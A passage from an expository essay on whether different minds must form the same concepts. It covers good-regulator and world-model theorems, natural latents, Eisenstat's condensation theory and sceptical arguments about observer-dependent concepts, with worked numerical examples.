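This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose closing a valve keeps a tank's water level constant in any weather. The best regulator is then a valve that never opens. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so by this definition it is a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly, so it has nothing to infer. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition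 of a model covers systems that have none. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth had proposed a repair in February 2021, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. He first lets the regulator see only some evidence $X$ about the state $S$, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then acts only on the probabilities $P(S|X)$. (He was unsure whether this also holds for entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for entropy.) But such a regulator is still only *equivalent* to one that calculates the probabilities and then acts on them.

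To force the regulator to have a model, Wentworth gives it a memory. It sees $X$, stores something, $M$, and then loses access to $X$. Later it receives further information $Y$, which determines what task it faces, and it must act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep the earlier information until it acts.
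- Storage is costly, so $M$ contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The tasks are varied enough. Whenever two values of $X$ imply different probabilities for $S$, there is at least one task in which they call for different actions.

Under these conditions, $M$ contains exactly the information in $P(S|X)$, though the regulator may encode it in any way. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities, the same action is best in every task, so remembering which one occurred would waste storage. $M$ must distinguish them if they imply different probabilities, because some task will then require different actions.

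Suppose a gambler watches ten flips of a coin like Carol's, whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Later, someone offers the gambler a ticket that pays a dollar if the next flip is heads. After $h$ heads in ten flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is $(h+1)/12$. If the gambler knows in advance that the ticket will cost 50 cents, one bit of memory is enough to record whether to buy it. But if the price could be anything up to a dollar, the gambler has to remember $h$ exactly. Six heads make the ticket worth 58 cents and seven make it worth 67, so at a price of 60 cents the gambler should buy after seven heads but not after six. The order of the flips never matters, so the 1,024 possible sequences reduce to eleven values of $h$, which take 3.46 bits to remember.

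The stored variable is a mediator between the evidence and the state, because anyone who knows $P(S|X)$ learns nothing more about $S$ from $X$. It is usually not a redund. For example, the number of heads so far is easy to work out from the ten flips, but the next flip gives little information about it.

If an exact natural latent exists between $X$ and $S$, however, the memory must hold it. For example, suppose the box contains either two dice numbered 1 to 6 or two numbered 7 to 12. A gambler who sees one die and will later bet on the other needs to remember only which pair was in the box, which is the natural latent. This holds in general because each value of an exact natural latent allows a different set of states, so different values always imply different probabilities.

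This is close to the theorem required for universality, but it covers only perfectly optimal bets and gives no error bound for almost optimal ones. Suppose the second die is very slightly more likely to show the same number as the first. A perfect gambler must then remember all twelve possible results, which takes 3.58 bits instead of 1. A real gambler would ignore the difference and lose almost nothing.

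### Adapting to new environments

More recent results allow for imperfect agents. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can cope with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model describes which variables are correlated and what would happen if someone changed one of them.

In their set-up, the agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as a prediction or a diagnosis. The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, including all their common causes, and the best decision must depend on their probabilities. Somebody intervenes on the environment, for instance by setting a variable to a fixed value or tossing a coin to decide whether to set it. The agent knows what the change is but can't practise in the new environment. If it makes the best decision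 after every such change, then in almost every environment its decisions are enough to work out the full causal structure and all the probabilities of the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions are environments in which effects on the expected utility cancel exactly.

The proof searches for the changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for carrying an umbrella in rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. It should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above a half. Now imagine a machine that makes it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the agent switches to carrying the umbrella at $q = 0.375$, we can solve

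$$q + (1-q)\,p = 0.5$$

and find that it treats the natural chance of rain $p$ as 0.2. Other interventions reveal the causal structure. Creating clouds should change the switching point, but tampering with a barometer should not, even though low readings and rain go together.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If its average score is within 0.02 of the best possible, the estimate of $p$ is off by at most about 0.016, and a shortfall of 0.04 allows an error of about 0.03. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to the shortfall $\delta$ as long as $\delta$ is small. Weak causal links may not show up at all. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make nearly optimal decisions after any of these changes.

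Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. To assess these patients without experimenting on them, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. But the theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which is far more than anyone expects of a doctor. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have less complete models. They also expected the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up on that case.

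### Reaching many goals

An agent may also have to pursue many goals in a single environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the rules never change. The agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the workshop, then press the button", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

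Let $P$ be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to another particular state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent that handles 101-step goals perfectly reveals the probability to within 0.07. An agent that does only half as well as possible reveals it to within 0.1. With goals of 10,001 steps, the perfect agent reveals it to within 0.007. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error scales roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$, which shrinks faster than this formula.

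The method relies on either-or goals. For example, one could find out how often a robot slips on an icy step by letting it choose between two goals: slip at most $k$ times in 100 attempts, or slip more than $k$ times. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. If its choice changes when $k$ is around 30, it must have information that the chance of slipping is about 30%.

The bound is loose for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the perfect agent with 101-step goals may reveal it only to within 0.0045, more than four times the probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can choose optimally without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

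They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act at random and see only part of their environment. Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent must have a predictive internal state to do well on average at suitable prediction tasks. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) is less favourable to universality, because it argues that agents may need an accurate model only of the transitions that decide whether they succeed. Two agents with different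 goals could then have accurate models of different things.

### What these results leave open

For the natural abstraction hypothesis, the main limitation of the theorems by Richens and his co-authors is that the researcher supplies the list of states or variables. The researcher can infer probabilities in those terms from the agent's behaviour, but the agent may represent them in quite different terms, or in no recognisable form. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

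The theorems do support an assumption of the translation theorem, that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about their observables. Two agents that can both reach many long-term goals in the same environment must have nearly the same information about its common transitions, whatever their architecture. The theorems don't establish whether the agents explain those transitions with the same latents.

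In the example of the two lights, an agent can do equally well with either theory if it only pursues goals with the lights as they are, but it needs the right theory if it must also cope with somebody unscrewing a bulb. Richens and colleagues make the general point that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because it is usually impossible to tell from the transition probabilities alone which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

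### The missing theorem

A selection theorem for natural latents would show that, under some realistic pressure, minds develop approximations of any natural latents in their environment. It would also need to show how the error depends on the strength of the pressure. Nobody has proved such a theorem. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments for it in the closing discussion of their 2025 paper, and present both as intuitive expectations.

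One argument assumes that a system must predict one observable from another using information that passes through a narrow channel. The best predictions require the channel to carry a mediator. The smallest mediator uses the least bandwidth, and when a natural latent exists, it is the smallest mediator.

This assumes that the system needs to predict everything about one observable that the other reveals. A mouse doesn't need to predict everything about a cat, and if its channel is narrow, it will do better to drop shared information irrelevant to its survival. What it keeps then depends on both its needs and the width of the channel. For Carol's two batches of coin flips, a system with room for one bit might store which side came up more often, and one with room for three or four bits might store the share of heads to the nearest tenth. These are different latents, so two minds under the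 same kind of pressure could still end up with different concepts.

The other argument, from robustness, is that a system that must keep working when any one of its inputs is missing or misleading should rely on information it can also get from its other inputs. Such a system should therefore tend to track redundantly encoded information, and a natural latent, when one exists, is the largest redund.

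The argument works well with two inputs, since losing either one leaves only the other. With more inputs, the selection pressure is too weak to support it. If the inputs are the two coins and the record of whether they match, a system can lose any one of them without losing information, yet the only redund is a constant. Selection for robustness to losing one input favours information that survives resampling, much of which may not belong to any redund.

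### What a learner can find

Both arguments also assume that a system under pressure will find the best thing to track. A reviewer of Chan and colleagues' article objected that a programme about what all minds learn ought to study learning, and that the work on natural abstractions had engaged too little with learning theory. Learning theory deals with how many examples a learner needs to find a pattern and how much computation the search takes.

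Some natural latents may be impossible to find in practice. Suppose there are many pairs of files, and each file has 100,000 random bits. In 99% of pairs, the bits at a fixed, secret set of positions add up to an even number in both files or an odd number in both. The files are otherwise unrelated. Whether the sum in the first file is even or odd is a natural latent to within 0.08 bits, which is very good by the theory's standards. But nobody knows a feasible way to discover the positions from examples, and some cryptography relies on problems of this type being hard. A learner who has not found the positions would treat the files as independent. Its predictions would differ from those of someone who knows the positions, so the translation theorem would not apply to them.

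The number of examples matters too, as *singular learning theory* makes clear. Defenders of the natural abstraction programme have looked to this theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, for the missing account of learning. In a neural network, many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, and some solutions allow much more of this freedom than others. The theory measures the freedom with a number $\lambda$, which is lower for solutions that still work well across a larger region of nearby settings. A Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ examples favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

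$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the average error per example. This gives a precise meaning to the "broad" optima in Wentworth's description of selection theorems.

Suppose a simple solution has $\lambda = 5$, and a more complicated one has $\lambda = 10$ but an error that is 0.01 lower per example. The learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 4,200 examples, and the complicated one after that. Two learners with the same architecture and environment could therefore hold different concepts because one has seen more data. They would agree again once both had seen enough.

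Critics of singular learning theory, including Joar Skalse, reply that it doesn't explain why the solutions with low $\lambda$ should be the ones that fit the world. Which solutions have low $\lambda$ depends on how an architecture turns parameters into behaviour, and a badly chosen architecture could favour useless ones. To establish universality, one would have to show that very different architectures, including brains, favour the same latents. The formula also describes a Bayesian learner with a lot of data, whereas real networks learn by changing their parameters in small steps, and the result can depend on their initial parameters and the data they are trained on first. Nor does the formula account for how much computation is needed. An ideal Bayesian learner would eventually discover the secret positions in the files, but only by weighing every possible set of them.

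## Condensation, a rival theory of concepts

A natural latent is a single concept that all the observables share. Everyday concepts overlap in more complicated ways. All trees have something in common, oaks have more in common with one another, and two oaks in the same wood also share a climate. In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory that covers all these levels. Like Wentworth and Lorell, he asks when two minds must end up with corresponding latents, but he starts from the problem of how to store information so that it is easy to look up.

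### Storing information for later questions

Claude Shannon's information theory, the source of entropy and mutual information, is about encoding data that someone will later read back in full. In November 2025 the alignment researcher Abram Demski reviewed Eisenstat's theory, *Condensation*, using the example of a diary of birds at a feeder. To save ink, the diarist gives the most common birds the shortest codes. Shannon proved that no code can be shorter on average than the entropy of what it records. But the codes that come closest to this limit tend to mix all the entries together, so the diarist may have to decode the whole diary to look up one bird.

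Demski illustrates condensation with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible, and shelf space and the clerk's thinking don't count. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it is better to put the equations in a third notebook tagged with both subjects. Otherwise the clerk has to fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

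Formally, the answers are random variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$, which Eisenstat calls the *given variables*. Each notebook is a latent $\Lambda_B$, where $B$ is the set of given variables it contributes to. There is one latent for every set, though most are usually empty, and the latents that contribute to a variable must together determine it. To answer a question about a set of variables $A$, one fetches every latent whose $B$ overlaps $A$. The cost is the *conditioned score*:

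$$S(A) = \sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} H(\Lambda_B \mid \Lambda_{\supsetneq B})$$

Here $\Lambda_{\supsetneq B}$ stands for the broader latents, those that contribute to everything in $B$ and to something else too. Whoever fetches $\Lambda_B$ always fetches these as well, so only the information that $\Lambda_B$ adds to them counts. (There is also a *simple score*, which adds up the plain entropies.)

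The fetched latents determine the answers, so $S(A)$ can't be less than $H(X_A)$, the entropy of the answers. An arrangement that achieves this minimum for every question is a *perfect condensation*.

### Three newspapers

Suppose three newspapers all report whether parliament passed a bill. The first two serve the same city and also report whether its football team won. Each paper also answers one yes-or-no question that the others don't. If all the answers are independent and yes and no are equally likely, the first two papers contain 3 bits each, the third contains 2, and the three together contain 5.

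A librarian could keep one file per paper, keep one file for everything, or sort the facts by which papers report them. Under the third method, the bill goes in a file for all three papers, the match in a file for the first two, and each remaining item in its own file.

| Question | Fewest bits possible | One file per paper | One file for everything | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
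| Third paper | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| First and second | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| First and third | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The sorted arrangement is perfect. If the librarian moved the match into the file for all three papers, answering a question about the third paper would take 3 bits instead of 2.

The entropies alone fix how much information each file must contain. In a perfect arrangement of three variables, the file common to all of them contains

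$$H(X_1)+H(X_2)+H(X_3)-H(X_1,X_2)-H(X_1,X_3)-H(X_2,X_3)+H(X_1,X_2,X_3)$$

bits. For the newspapers this is $3+3+2-4-4-4+5 = 1$, which is the bill.

The same formula shows why many systems have no perfect condensation. For two coins and a record of whether they match, it gives $1+1+1-2-2-2+2 = -1$, and no file can contain minus one bit. However the information is arranged in files, at least one question requires a quarter of a bit more than the minimum. Demski notes that even approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible because the information common to three variables can be negative.

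*A summary of condensation*, which Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang published in March 2026, works through a larger example with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters in two groups, and all the clusters have roughly the same shape. One model generates the points in sequence, each from all those before it. This is perfect for a question about all 36 points but very bad for a question about the last one, which requires the whole sequence. A model that generates everything from one block of random numbers, as many image generators do, has a similar fault. The best arrangement Gillen and Chiang try has one latent for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre, and one for the common shape. It is slightly short of perfect because a few points do not locate a cluster's centre exactly.

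### When two arrangements must agree

Eisenstat proves that an arrangement is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions. First, each variable alone determines every latent that contributes to it. Second, each latent is independent of the latents that are neither broader nor narrower than it, given the broader ones.

His agreement theorem compares two perfect arrangements, $\Lambda$ and $M$, of the same variables. Let $\Lambda_{\supseteq B}$ be the latent for $B$ together with the latents for all larger sets containing $B$, and define $M_{\supseteq B}$ the same way. Then for every $B$, $\Lambda_{\supseteq B}$ and $M_{\supseteq B}$ determine each other.

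The newspaper example shows why. One librarian's files for the first two papers, including the file for all three, contain the bill and the match, and either paper reveals both facts. A second librarian can reconstruct each of these papers from the files tagged with it, so each paper's collection of files also determines both facts. The two collections are independent given the files they share. The shared files are therefore a mediator between the collections, and the bill and the match are a redund. Any mediator determines any redund, so the shared files determine the bill and the match. The theorem thus rests on the same fact as the main theorem about natural latents, applied once for each pair of collections that has to be compared.

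The theorem matches a latent only in combination with the broader ones. Suppose the second librarian records whether the match and the bill had the same outcome (both a success or both a failure) instead of who won the match. This arrangement is perfect too, because anyone who fetches that file also fetches the one about the bill and can work out who won. But the two librarians' files for the first two papers share no information. A person would probably say only one of these files contains a sensible concept, but the theory doesn't distinguish between them.

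For imperfect arrangements, the argument about mediators and redunds gives an error bound. For a concept that two variables share, it is

$$H(\Lambda_{\supseteq\{1,2\}}\mid M_{\supseteq\{1,2\}}) \le I(M_{\ni 1};M_{\ni 2}\mid M_{\supseteq\{1,2\}}) + H(\Lambda_{\supseteq\{1,2\}}\mid X_1) + H(\Lambda_{\supseteq\{1,2\}}\mid X_2)$$

where $M_{\ni 1}$ is everything in $M$ that contributes to $X_1$. The first term measures how far the second arrangement's latents depend on one another in ways that their common part doesn't explain. The other two measure how hard it is to recover the first arrangement's latents from a single variable.

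*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) connects these errors to the score. A question's excess score, $S(A)-H(X_A)$, is the sum of two nonnegative quantities. One is a KL divergence that measures unexplained dependence between the fetched latents, and the other is the uncertainty about those latents that remains once the answers are known. So if every question's score is within $\epsilon$ bits of the minimum in both arrangements, each of the three terms in the bound is at most $\epsilon$, and the total error is at most $3\epsilon$. Repeating the step for a concept that $k$ variables share gives a bound of $(2k-1)\epsilon$.

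This bound becomes poor when $k$ is large, but Eisenstat's general theorem is more flexible. It allows a comparison with a somewhat larger collection of the other arrangement's latents, to catch information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts. It can also rule out unwanted latents using groups of variables instead of one variable at a time, so the number of steps never has to exceed the number of latents in the arrangement.

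### When one example isn't enough

A low score on every question is hard to achieve. Suppose the given variables are a thousand flips of a coin like Carol's, and the common latent is the coin's bias to the nearest tenth. A question about all thousand flips takes about 730 bits to answer, close to the minimum of 726. A question about a single flip takes about 4 bits, when the minimum is 1, because the clerk has to fetch the whole bias file to report one flip.

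Wentworth and Lorell ran into the same difficulty with the example of a dog. Nobody can recognise a dog from one atom, so requiring each observable to reveal the latent is too strict. But requiring only that all the atoms except one reveal it is too lenient, because people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. A natural compromise is to require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal it. The obvious way to formalise this fails because information can be hidden in combinations of atoms, as in the example of whether the coins match.

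In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat replaces the low score with a compromise of this kind, which he calls *almost perfect condensation*. It has three conditions:

- There are not too many latents.
- Any sufficiently large sample of the variables that a latent contributes to nearly determines that latent.
- Any two collections of latents that each include all their own broader latents are nearly independent given what they have in common.

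A low score for every question implies the second and third conditions, but they don't imply it, since they don't require small questions to have low scores. Eisenstat's example has many dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of a few rolls of different dice, say two, and each die contributes to many observations. The biases are the latents, provided that no two dice contribute to nearly the same observations.

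That proviso matters for how well two arrangements match. Eisenstat calls latents *well separated* if any two of them contribute to clearly different sets of variables. When both arrangements are almost perfect and well separated, he expects their latents to correspond one to one. If only one is well separated, each of its latents corresponds to a group in the other. Otherwise, each latent is determined only by some small set of latents in the other arrangement. He says such theorems can be proved but doesn't fully state or prove them, and he notes that even the definition doesn't have a good reference yet.

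Many natural examples seem to belong to the last case. One is a random walk, in which a position moves one step up or down at a time. One observer summarises a walk of about a thousand steps by the position at step 512, then by the positions at the midpoints of each half, and so on. Another observer starts at step 500. Given the position at the starting step, the parts of the walk before and after it are independent, so neither choice is better. But knowing the position at step 500 still leaves about 2.8 of the 5.5 bits of uncertainty about the position at step 512. Eisenstat expects a few of one observer's latents to determine each of the other's with reasonable accuracy.

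This example counts against Chan and colleagues' claim 1b, that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. The two observers understand the walk equally well and could translate for each other, but they share no concepts. Eisenstat sees a similar problem in pictures. If a tree's trunk and a large branch are similar in size, a viewer may need to see the branch to work out the tree's overall shape, and then the two latents aren't well separated. Physicists face a version of this problem when they choose coarse-grained variables for a magnet near its critical temperature, where the patches of aligned atoms come in all sizes.

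### Comparison with natural latents

| | Natural latents | Condensation |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts that only some variables share | A separate latent for each chosen group of observables | One arrangement covers every group |
| Exact solution | Every observable determines the latent, which makes them all independent | Every variable determines all the latents that contribute to it, and broader latents explain the dependence between narrower ones |
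| What the observers must have in common | Probabilities of the observables, and a way of dividing them up | The same, for the given variables |
| What the second observer needs | Any mediator | A good arrangement of latents for every group of variables |
| What matches | One latent with another | A latent and all the broader ones with their counterparts |

The newspapers have a perfect condensation but no exact natural latent. The bill is the only news found in all three papers, and given the bill, the first two still share a bit of information about the match. Smaller groups of papers do have natural latents. For the first two papers, the bill and the match together form one.

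Gillen and Chiang show how to convert any natural latent into a condensation with at most twice the error, by putting the latent in the file common to all the variables and each variable in a file of its own. In the other direction, one can choose any group of variables in a condensation and bundle all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. The bundle is a mediator, but one may need all but one of the variables to recover it. It is a natural latent in the usual sense only if the group has almost no finer structure. For the three newspapers, the bundle consists of the bill and the match. One can recover both from any two papers, but the third paper alone contains nothing about the match.

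They also derive the agreement of two natural latents as a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. The guarantee about condensation is richer than the translation theorem's, but it requires Bob to have organised his information in a particular way, whereas the translation theorem lets him use any mediator.

The two theories differ in what the agreed variables are. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables as parts of the world at different places or times. Eisenstat avoids the word "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. His agreed variables can be questions that interest someone or concepts they already have. This makes the theory more widely applicable, but two minds may need some common concepts before the theorem can be used to show that they share others.

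### Demski's assessment and the objections

Demski had long wanted a theory of data structures to complement the existing theory of algorithms, and he considers condensation the first real progress towards one. Unlike a theory of pure compression, it favours sorting information into parts that someone can use separately. But he doesn't think it is a good model of thinking, because it counts only the effort of retrieving information, so a latent that would take a billion years to compute is as good as any other.

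He also finds the rules of the information desk artificial. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on the clerk fetching every notebook with a matching tag. One reader objected that a notebook for each question is always perfect. This is true if people ask one question at a time, as the newspaper table shows. The sorted files are better only because somebody may ask about two newspapers together.

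If several questions are treated as a single, more complicated question, and the clerk can choose notebooks more cleverly, the best policy is to write a separate compressed answer to every possible question, and the common concepts disappear. Demski suggests also penalizing the use of shelf space. Everything goes into one compressed file if only storage matters, and every question gets its own file if only retrieval matters. When both matter, notebooks on common topics might be worth having. Nobody has yet developed this into a replacement for Eisenstat's theory.

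How often each question is asked matters only if no perfect condensation exists, because a perfect condensation is the best arrangement for every question. For the two coins and the record of whether they match, storing each variable in its own file means that a question about one variable requires reading 1 bit, a question about two requires 2 bits, and a question about all three requires 3 bits. With a single file containing both coins, any question requires reading 2 bits. The better arrangement therefore depends on whether people more often ask about one variable or about all three, so two minds that look at the same world with different interests could reasonably choose different latents.

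In the discussion under the review, a reader asked why condensation should give any hope for interpretability, since different AI systems might not organise information similarly. Demski replied that the theorem is some evidence that they would, because it proves this under certain conditions. The reader still worried that mathematical theories of alignment tend to rely on questionable assumptions and leave out crucial matters such as the amount of computation required. The objection has force here, because the theorem proves agreement only between minds that condense well and doesn't show that training produces such minds.

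Eisenstat is less inclined than Wentworth to think there is one correct way to represent the world. According to Demski, he considers Wentworth's theory too objective and is looking for what agents can have in common without it. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this view, because it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

### From probabilities to programs and data

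The theory also has an algorithmic version, which replaces random variables with particular strings and entropy with program length. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of a picture of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, one string describes red squares in general, two more describe the individual squares, another gives the background colour, and a main program combines them. Reproducing a whole square this way takes close to the minimum length, but reproducing a single pixel is wasteful.

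This version handles small pieces of information poorly. Suppose 70% of the digits in a random string of ones and zeros are ones. A thousand such digits can be compressed to about 881 bits, but storing each digit separately takes at least 1,000, because no file can be shorter than one bit. Recording the 70% figure then saves no space, so the theory gives no reason to record it. Demski has suggested using symbols that count as different lengths, so that an expected digit counts as less than one bit. Eisenstat has a similar idea, in which the main program assigns probabilities to the other strings and each string's counted length depends on how improbable it is.

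Eisenstat's theory specifies what a good arrangement is but gives no procedure for finding one. The number of possible sets of variables doubles with each new variable, so eight words allow 255 latents and fifty allow about $10^{15}$.

An experiment from April 2026 avoided the search by taking candidate latents from language models, including the 2019 model GPT-2 small. The experimenter ran 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories through the models, extracted yes-or-no features from their internal activity by several methods, and assigned each feature to the word positions with which it shared information. The best method found a feature for the phrase "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about all eight positions. On random passages from the web, however, no method did noticeably better than storing every word separately. Word positions are a poor choice of variable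 for such passages, because "the fourth word" has no consistent role, so this result doesn't show that ordinary text has no concepts. The experiment ranked methods of extracting features but didn't test whether two good arrangements of the same text contain corresponding latents, as Eisenstat's theorem predicts.

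## The view that concepts depend on the observer

The agreement theorems for natural latents and for condensation both start with two minds that already agree on which variables need explaining and how probable their values are. Sceptics think this prior agreement accounts for nearly all of the agreement about concepts that the theorems derive. On their view, people share concepts with one another, and with AI systems that learned from human data, because they have similar senses, deal with the same things and have similar aims. Sceptics expect that a mind that differed enough in these respects would form different concepts of the same world.

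### Senses, goals and the pixel game

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues for this view by removing one similarity between systems at a time. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. A tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history would still have no concept of Bulgaria, because its brain can't form one. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers, but the few humans who understand the dance had to study it for years.

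His most precise example is a game on a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. The "halves" player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The "rim" player scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the central 4 by 4 square. If both players must be short programs, neither can store a separate instruction for every pixel. The halves player will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the rim player "rim" and "centre". The two pairs of concepts have no information in common, because each half of the grid contains eight central pixels and ten rim pixels. The players have the same senses, world and memory limits, and differ only in what they score points for.

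Harwood concludes that minds converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. A hypothesis with so many conditions comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

A defender replied in the comments that only the environment has to be similar. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared light, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. The defender argued that a weak or specialised system may use only a few natural abstractions, whereas a capable general-purpose one needs nearly all of them. It could in principle simulate every particle instead, but only with exponentially more computation or data. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge. Studying such systems would therefore test the hypothesis, provided that researchers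 don't judge whether a system is general-purpose by checking whether it has familiar concepts.

The pixel game is a less damaging counterexample to the natural abstraction hypothesis than it looks. The grid starts in a random configuration, and if the pixels are independent, no pixel gives information about another. The only exact natural latent is then a constant, so the grid contains no natural abstractions for the players to share, and their concepts come entirely from the scoring rules. But the game shows that a mind can need concepts that aren't natural latents of its environment.

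### The argument from scale

The sceptical case is stronger when based on the observer's physical size than on arbitrary goals. An observer can learn about the world only by interacting with it, and every interaction takes place at some scale. Dogs and chairs matter to creatures that are one or two metres tall and live for decades. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the speed of a gear is useful information a few feet away but not in another galaxy.

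AI systems inherit the human scale from their training data. Cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see, microphones record the range that human ears can hear, and people choose what to photograph and write about. A vision model and a language model may both arrive at something like the concept of a car because both learned what is common to the ways people photograph and describe cars. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures to the training data would widen the range, but human instruments and human theories produced those data too. Similarities between separately trained networks could therefore show that the networks share a niche, rather than that any mind would form the same concepts. A model trained only on simulations of quantum systems, or only on the distribution of galaxies, might form concepts that no person could match to anything familiar.

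Even a mind with data from every scale might not be able to fit everything into a single set of concepts. In physics, the wave theory of light should turn into the simpler ray theory as the wavelength shrinks. But where rays bunch together, as in the bright curve on the surface of a cup of coffee, ray theory predicts infinite brightness. The real pattern consists of wave fringes arranged around a shape that only ray theory explains. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that cases where the two theories meet need concepts that belong to neither theory alone. If he is right, a good concept at one scale isn't always a rough version of a good concept at the next.

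An observer's size and interests determine which questions are worth asking, but not the answers, so this dependence does not make concepts subjective. For example, anyone who asks what distant regions of a gas have in common will find that temperature summarises it.

In his conversation with Wentworth, Soto further suggested that pressure, volume and temperature may be a good summary only of what an observer's sense organs can detect, since those organs can distinguish only some states of a gas. Wentworth replied that the same three quantities also summarise the information in the gas's present state about a single particle's position much later, so even an observer who cares only about that particle should use them. He made an exception for an observer interested in the tenth binary digit of the particle's position, who has no use for any summary because nobody can predict that digit better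 than chance.

Wentworth seems to be right about gases, because a gas quickly loses almost all information except large-scale properties such as temperature. But a forest keeps a great deal of information for days, years or centuries, so observers have a real choice about what to track.

### Natural kinds and pluralism

Philosophers use the term *natural kinds* for categories that follow the structure of the world rather than human convention. Chemical elements are the standard example. The universality hypothesis resembles the view that many of our categories are natural kinds, although it also covers artefacts such as cars, whose status philosophers dispute. It is also close to *convergent realism*, the view that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth about a world that exists independently of minds.

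Conventionalists object that people invent their categories. The pluralists' objection is harder to answer, because they agree that the world has real structure but think it supports several incompatible classifications. The philosopher John Dupré calls his version "promiscuous realism". Lungfish, for example, are more closely related to cows than to salmon. Someone who classifies animals by descent will group lungfish with cows, while someone who studies swimming will group them with salmon. Neither is mistaken, since common descent explains similarities in the animals' genes and skeletons, and life in water explains similarities in their shape.

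The mathematics allows for this, because different groups of animals, or different facts about the same animals, can have different natural latents. But then two minds could use only natural concepts and still have few in common. Universality would depend mostly on claim 1c, that any general-purpose mind can *learn* the concepts it doesn't yet have. A biologist can easily learn both ways of classifying a lungfish, but Harwood's example of the honeybees suggests that learning another mind's concepts can be much harder, and that a mind may never do it without a special reason.

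Some sceptics also argue that temperature is a convenient summary and not part of nature's own structure. Their reason is that temperature in a simple gas corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but a box full of light also has a temperature and contains no molecules. This is a weak objection to natural latents because their definition doesn't depend on what the regions are made of, so regions of light can satisfy it as well as regions of gas.

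Mass is a better example for the sceptics. In Newton's physics, the mass of two bodies together is the sum of their masses, but in relativity this is only approximately true. Physicists kept the word and most of the numbers but changed what the concept means. The two theories can be translated into each other approximately, but only within a limited range of conditions.

### Too many natural abstractions

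In December 2022, Steiner objected that natural abstractions may be too common to be useful. People have many ways of talking about one another, and several of them include a concept called "human values". An economist might mean the preferences that show up in what people buy, and a therapist might mean what people say matters to them. If none of these concepts is natural, an AI may not share any of them. But if one is natural, the others probably are too, and there may be a continuous range of concepts between them. In that case, the structure of the world would rule out most other concepts, but people would still have to choose very carefully among those that remain.

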